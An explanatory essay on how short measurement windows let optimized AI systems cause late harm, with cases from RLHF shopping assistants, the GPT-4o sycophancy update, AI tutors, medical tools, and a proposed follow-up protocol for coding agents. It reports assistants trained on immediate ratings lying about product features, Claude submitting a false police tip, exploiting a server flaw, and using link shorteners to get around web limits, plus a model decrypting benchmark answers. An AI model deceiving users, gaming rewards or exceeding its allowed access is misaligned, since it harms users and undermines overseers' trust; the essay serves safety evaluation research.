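| Benchmark | The last test finishes | The next programmer can't extend the code |
| Product experiment | Two weeks of usage data are in | Users stop trusting the product in the third month |

Developers usually use episode rewards and raters' judgments to train a model, which changes the model itself. They more often use benchmarks and product experiments to select among finished models. Researchers can also use a score only to evaluate a system, without anyone changing the system in response. Only training and selection optimize for the score, so evidence from a system that was only evaluated can show that a short measurement window gives misleading results, but not that an incentive caused harm.

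### What a judge has to guess

A judge who reads only the transcript, the record of what a model wrote and did, has to decide when the measurement window closes. The transcript contains everything needed to check a mathematical proof, but the quality of advice about which television to buy depends on how the purchase turns out. The judge has to forecast that outcome, and the model's own words can influence the forecast.

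Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, express this problem mathematically. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common practice of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. In simplified form, they distinguish

foresight value = Σ_s b(s | z) · U(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ_s P(s) · U(s, z).

Here, s is a possible state of the world, z is the user's state of mind after the conversation, and U is the benefit the user later gets. The user's belief b depends on the conversation, but the probability P does not.

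Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and there is a 10 percent chance that the one on sale has it. A suitable purchase is worth 0.8, an unsuitable one −1, and leaving without buying 0. The customer leaves if the chatbot admits that the chance is small, but buys if the chatbot dishonestly makes them 90 percent sure. The dishonest answer has a foresight value of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.62, so a judge who believes what the customer believes will reward it, even though its hindsight value is 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.82.

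### Training on hindsight

Liang and colleagues address this by showing the judge an outcome before asking for a rating. Real outcomes take time and can hurt people, so a language model simulates them. Developers can keep the conversation out of the simulator's prompt so the chatbot's claims don't affect the prediction.

This removes the chatbot's incentive to distort the forecast, but it doesn't stop the chatbot from exploiting errors already in it. The conversation still affects what the customer buys, so if the simulator overrates certain products, training could teach the chatbot to steer customers toward them.

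To test the remedy, Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as shopping assistants. Each customer chose among three products whose features only the assistant could see. A larger model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations, which gave 10,000 comparisons for training. The simulated customer rated the service immediately in one version of the training, and in the other only after learning something about how the purchase had turned out.

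Training the assistant on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction but pushed customers' true utility below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. Training it on hindsight ratings raised both satisfaction and utility. In simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advising, training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility.

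Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two trained versions of Llama-3-8B.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

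A company that saw only the first row would think the assistants equally good. The difference of 0.05 points is about a third of its standard error.

The 200 people saw only 10 shopping scenarios, with answers the researchers had generated in advance. Significance tests that treat each person as independent evidence therefore make the results look more certain than they are. But Liang and colleagues report that the assistant trained on hindsight consistently did better across the scenarios, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

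This is unusually direct evidence that a short window causes harm, because the researchers trained one model on the short-run measure and, for the other, changed only when the simulated customer gave its rating. Liang and colleagues describe the result as reward hacking. However, the experiment doesn't test a long delay. The participants learned the outcome in the same session, and the outcome was a product feature that the researchers already knew. Simulating whether a student will remember algebra next June is much harder, and the simulator's errors would matter more.

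### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI used short-run reactions both to train GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and to decide whether to release the updated version. OpenAI says its April 25 update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Before releasing an update, the company also tests it on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their preferences between paired answers, and how they use the product.

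DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some of OpenAI's testers thought the new model seemed slightly "off", but the company launched it because of good results from the user experiment. Users soon complained that the model flattered them, and by April 29 OpenAI was withdrawing the update. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In a later post quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it added that the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal.

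The user experiment was a poor check on the training because both relied on the same ratings. A model that has learned to get a thumbs-up will probably get one in the experiment too, whether or not its answers help people. Usage data might have revealed a problem eventually, but people who enjoy flattery may well use a product more in the first weeks.

OpenAI also thinks several changes that each looked beneficial on their own may together have made the model too flattering. Testing each change separately would miss this combined effect, but a holdout group that stays on the old model through several updates could detect it.

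The case shows little about how much late harm an AI system can do, because users noticed the flattery within days and OpenAI reversed the update before anyone could have studied its effects on them over months. A fault that users enjoyed and didn't recognize would have been harder to catch, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### Practice scores and unaided exams

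Schools allow a longer follow-up because students who practice with an AI system later take exams without it. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave some high school mathematics students an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 and gave others a version restricted so that it would guide them. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* compares their scores with those of students who had neither.

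| Version | Score in practice, with AI | Score on the exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The practice scores were used only to assess the students' work, not to train or select the chatbot, so the lower exam scores were not harm caused by an optimizer. But a school that chose software by practice scores would be an optimizer. If only the unrestricted chatbot were on sale, the school would buy it and its students would learn less. If both versions were on sale, it would choose the guided tutor, which did no detectable harm. The harm from optimizing a bad score therefore depends partly on the available options.

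A larger trial found harm with no early gain to obscure it. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 University of Maryland instructors, whose courses had 2,379 students, to teach with or without a GPT-4o tutor in fall 2025. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, but the statistical evidence for it was weaker.

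Liu and colleagues found that the tutor's effect on homework scores was zero or negative, so a university that judged the tutor by homework would have had no reason to adopt it and might have had some warning. Students' behavior was a stronger warning sign. In the same-course comparison, recorded participation in online activities, such as discussions and quizzes, fell by 0.90 standard deviations. Students asked for information, explanations or solutions in about 74 percent of their requests to the tutor, and for feedback on their own work in under 1 percent.

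The researchers randomized instructors, so the trial has far fewer independent units than its number of students suggests. If an unusually strict grader were assigned the tutor, a whole class's grades would fall. The effect may also depend on age and on how students use the software. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, contrasts the trial with another study that found tentative evidence of benefits for struggling middle school students who practiced a little mathematics with AI.

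Neither trial separates what students never learned from what they learned and then forgot. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, designed an experiment that can. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, some with AI and some without, then took unaided tests immediately and a week later. If AI users matched the other students on the first test but did worse on the second, the harm would be to retention, and a same-day test would miss it.

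### Sepsis doses and nursing facility stays

Medical AI can have the same measurement window as the hospital whose records it learns from. Several research groups have used reinforcement learning to work out drug doses for sepsis from the records of past intensive care patients. The designer has to decide which patients count as successes, but the records may show only whether a patient left the hospital alive.

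Suppose that under one dosing plan, 20 of every 100 patients die in the hospital and 5 more die by day 90. Under another, 15 die in the hospital and 12 more die by day 90. A system that learns from in-hospital survival will choose the second plan, although 27 patients die under it instead of 25. This can happen even if the doses don't delay any deaths. If hospitals that use the second plan also send more dying patients to hospice, fewer patients die in the hospital, and the system will wrongly attribute that drop to the doses.

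The best-known system of this kind, the AI Clinician of 2018, avoided the problem in training because its developers rewarded it for patients' survival to 90 days. But when they tested it on records from a second group of hospitals, they had to use deaths in the hospital. This is safer than training on in-hospital deaths and testing on 90-day survival, though discharge practices could still have affected the results of that test.

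nH Predict, a tool from a UnitedHealth subsidiary, estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility or similar setting after leaving the hospital. If such a tool learns from the length of past stays, it also learns how payment rules affected those stays. If an insurer then ends coverage on the predicted day, actual stays will match the predictions more closely, and the tool will look more accurate even if patients go home too weak to manage. Finding that harm requires counting deaths and returns to the hospital after coverage ends.

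In November 2023 the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that it used the nH Predict tool to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to continue. The remaining claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept its promises about who decides on coverage, so the plaintiffs could win without establishing how often a shorter stay led to a death.

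### A false tip to the police

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in a form on a police site and claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

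Anthropic found the tip on September 28, after 72 days, and told the police on October 7. The police, who had not known about it, then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. The police called the delay unacceptable. If the tip had reached a detective, they could have spent more than two months looking for someone who didn't exist.

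Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this incident and several others. In the other cases, Claude exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Anthropic describes most of this behavior as persistence, meaning that the model works around an obstacle instead of stopping, and considers the real-world impact minimal. Anthropic does not attribute the false tip to a reward, so the case is not evidence that an optimizer caused harm, but it does illustrate why routine follow-up matters.

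The transcript contained the form and its text from the first day, so a judge who read it could have objected immediately. But only the police had information about whether a detective acted on the tip, and they didn't know to look for it.

#### How Anthropic searched its records

Anthropic could find old incidents because it had kept its transcripts. Earlier in 2026, it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude broke into real organizations' systems. The search missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff came across the missed transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January.

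The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 percent, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four break-ins and no others as serious. An AI reviewer made it possible to read millions of transcripts, but a reviewer from the same family as the model under review may overlook the same things.

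*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched for break-ins first and looked for less serious cases afterward. That order is sensible in an emergency, but it delays the discovery of small harms that may be much more common. Rijo also notes that Anthropic doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the behavior is becoming more frequent from one model to the next.

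### A protocol for following AI agents

The hospital studies and these AI cases suggest the following steps for a developer who wants to detect late harm and learn whether a score caused it.

1. Log every action with identifiers that will still work months later. Record the episode, the exact *checkpoint* (a saved version of a model in training), and whatever the action touched outside the system, such as the receipt number of a web form.
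2. Choose the later outcomes, the follow-up dates and the weight of each kind of harm before seeing any results.
3. Keep the environment running after the score is final, and let other people or programs use what the agent left behind.
4. Keep a random share of the work on the old model as a holdout.
5. Compare checkpoints that have had more and less training on the score. If the score causes the harm, the harm should generally grow with the training.
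6. If the score has a fixed cutoff in time, check whether failures dip just before it and jump just after it.

AI developers can do some of this better than hospital researchers can. Developers can start several checkpoints from exactly the same situation, whereas a patient can't be admitted to two hospitals at once. They can also choose how much optimization each checkpoint receives, while Wu and Shen had to estimate each hospital's exposure to a payment cut.

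### A coding agent followed for 90 days

Suppose a company trains a coding agent by giving it a reward of 1 when a reviewer merges its change (adds it to the product's main code) and 0 otherwise. The measurement window closes at the merge. The company cares whether the change still works 90 days later, and counts it as failed if someone has to undo or repair it by then.

The company saves four checkpoints and randomly assigns 2,000 comparable tasks to each. Every change has an identifier that links later repairs to the checkpoint that wrote the change. The numbers are invented.

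| Training steps on the merge reward | Merged, per 1,000 tasks | Failed by day 90, per 1,000 tasks | Still working on day 90, per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 48 | 552 |
| 1,000 | 680 | 61 | 619 |
| 2,000 | 740 | 104 | 636 |
| 4,000 | 780 | 187 | 593 |

The score rises with every round of training, but the number of changes that still work rises only until step 2,000 and then falls. Between the last two checkpoints, the agent gains 40 merges per 1,000 tasks but loses 43 working changes, which meets the definition of hacking the window. A company that compared only the first and last checkpoints would see both numbers improve and could miss the fall after step 2,000.

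With 2,000 tasks per checkpoint, the drop of 43 per 1,000 has a standard error of about 15, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

#### Choosing outcomes and denominators

The best checkpoint depends on how bad a failure is. In the last column, a failed change counts as no worse than an unmerged one. If each failure instead cancels the value of one working change, the four checkpoints score 504, 558, 532 and 406, and the company should stop at step 1,000. The team has to set the weight given to failures before seeing the table, because afterwards it could pick a weight that justifies either choice.

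Among merged changes, the failure rate rises from 8 percent at the first checkpoint to 24 percent at the last. Part of that rise could come from the better-trained agent getting harder tasks merged, since hard tasks fail more often. Using all assigned tasks as the denominator, not just merged ones, avoids this problem. A similar change in which patients were admitted complicates the heart failure mortality figures.

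#### Running the clock forward

The company can sometimes avoid waiting 90 days. For tasks from old projects, it already has the changes programmers made next. It can apply three months of those changes to the agent's code and rerun the tests, perhaps in an hour. Some changes will conflict with the agent's code only because the agent solved the problem differently, so a conflict doesn't prove the work is bad. The company can also give another programmer the next feature request and time how long it takes to build on each checkpoint's code.

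A replay can only reveal problems that somebody thought to include. If the agent's code slowly fills a disk, but the replay never stores real data, the code will pass. So the company still needs to follow some real changes for the full 90 days, and it can use them to check whether the replay predicts what happens.

#### Keeping the holdout separate

If all the checkpoints work on the same code, tangled code left by the last one can make the others' changes fail too. The company should therefore assign whole repositories (separate bodies of code) to each checkpoint and leave some to the old model.

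Testing many changes from the same repository makes the results less precise, because those changes tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose each checkpoint's 2,000 tasks come from 40 repositories with 50 tasks each, and the correlation between outcomes in the same repository is 0.02. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.02, or about 2, and the standard error rises from 15 to about 22 per 1,000. The drop of 43 per 1,000 is then only about two standard errors, so the company would want more repositories.

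#### Tracing the failures to the score

Long training of any kind could cause more failures at later checkpoints. To test this, the company can train another copy for 4,000 steps on the same tasks but give the reward only after a simulated 90 days. If that copy's changes fail much less often, the timing of the reward probably caused the extra failures. Liang and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with their shopping assistants.

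#### Failures around a cutoff

After seeing these results, the company might stop rewarding merged changes that fail within 7 days. An agent could then earn more by writing sounder code or by delaying failures. For example, it might hide an error with a temporary setting that expires the following week.

| Day after the merge | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures expected from a smooth curve | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
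| Failures observed | 5 | 4 | 3 | 16 | 15 | 14 |

In this example, 18 failures are missing before the cutoff and 18 extra ones appear after it. Chance typically changes the sum, 36, by only about 8. But weekly software releases could produce a similar pattern if a change merged on release day doesn't reach customers until the next release. To rule that out, a company could run the same test on changes from before the new rule, or use a 10-day cutoff in some repositories.

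### Where the hospital methods fall short

AI developers have nothing like Medicare's record of deaths. The harm from an AI agent may appear in a police database, a customer's accounts or a student's exam results, and the people who hold those records often don't know that an AI system was involved. Lasting identifiers help only if those people can report back to the developer. Such reports sometimes arrive by luck. Rijo mentions that the operator of a link-shortening service that Claude had used contacted Anthropic.

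Developers can track changes to their own code more reliably than the effects of advice. They could make it easier for people outside the company to report harm by having agents identify themselves whenever they submit a form or change a file, and include a reference number and an address for complaints. A police department could then search for entries made by agents without waiting for a call. Harm that leaves no record, such as a user's gradual loss of confidence in her own judgment, would still go uncounted unless researchers surveyed people in both the exposed group and the holdout.

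Models also change much faster than hospitals. The version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT launched in May 2024 and had received five major updates by May 2025 (Willison, 2025), an average of one about every ten weeks. A 90-day follow-up would often end after the company had replaced the model. The result would come too late to protect that model's users, but it would still be useful if the next model learned from the same kind of reward. Developers should therefore record the reward and training data used for each checkpoint, and pool the results across models that share them.

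Replacing models also makes slow harm harder to attribute. If a user has four different models in a year and then does badly, a follow-up of any one model won't explain why. A year-long holdout could measure the models' combined effect, but a company may reasonably refuse to keep people on a much worse model or to withhold a fix for a known safety problem.

A more unusual difficulty is that a model may recognize that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure information on the web, and decrypted the answers. A model that can identify a benchmark might also notice that an environment keeps running after an episode would usually end. If it behaved better during that extra time, the follow-up would understate the harm in ordinary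 use.

Developers can keep an agent from knowing which real episodes they will follow by choosing them only after they end. If they randomly pick 1 percent of last week's coding tasks for a 90-day follow-up, the agent could not have known from a task whether it would be picked. The agent could still learn that follow-up happens, and if the 90-day results feed into its training, day 90 becomes the new cutoff. Developers would then need to keep some of the follow-up results out of the reward and follow a few episodes well beyond day 90.
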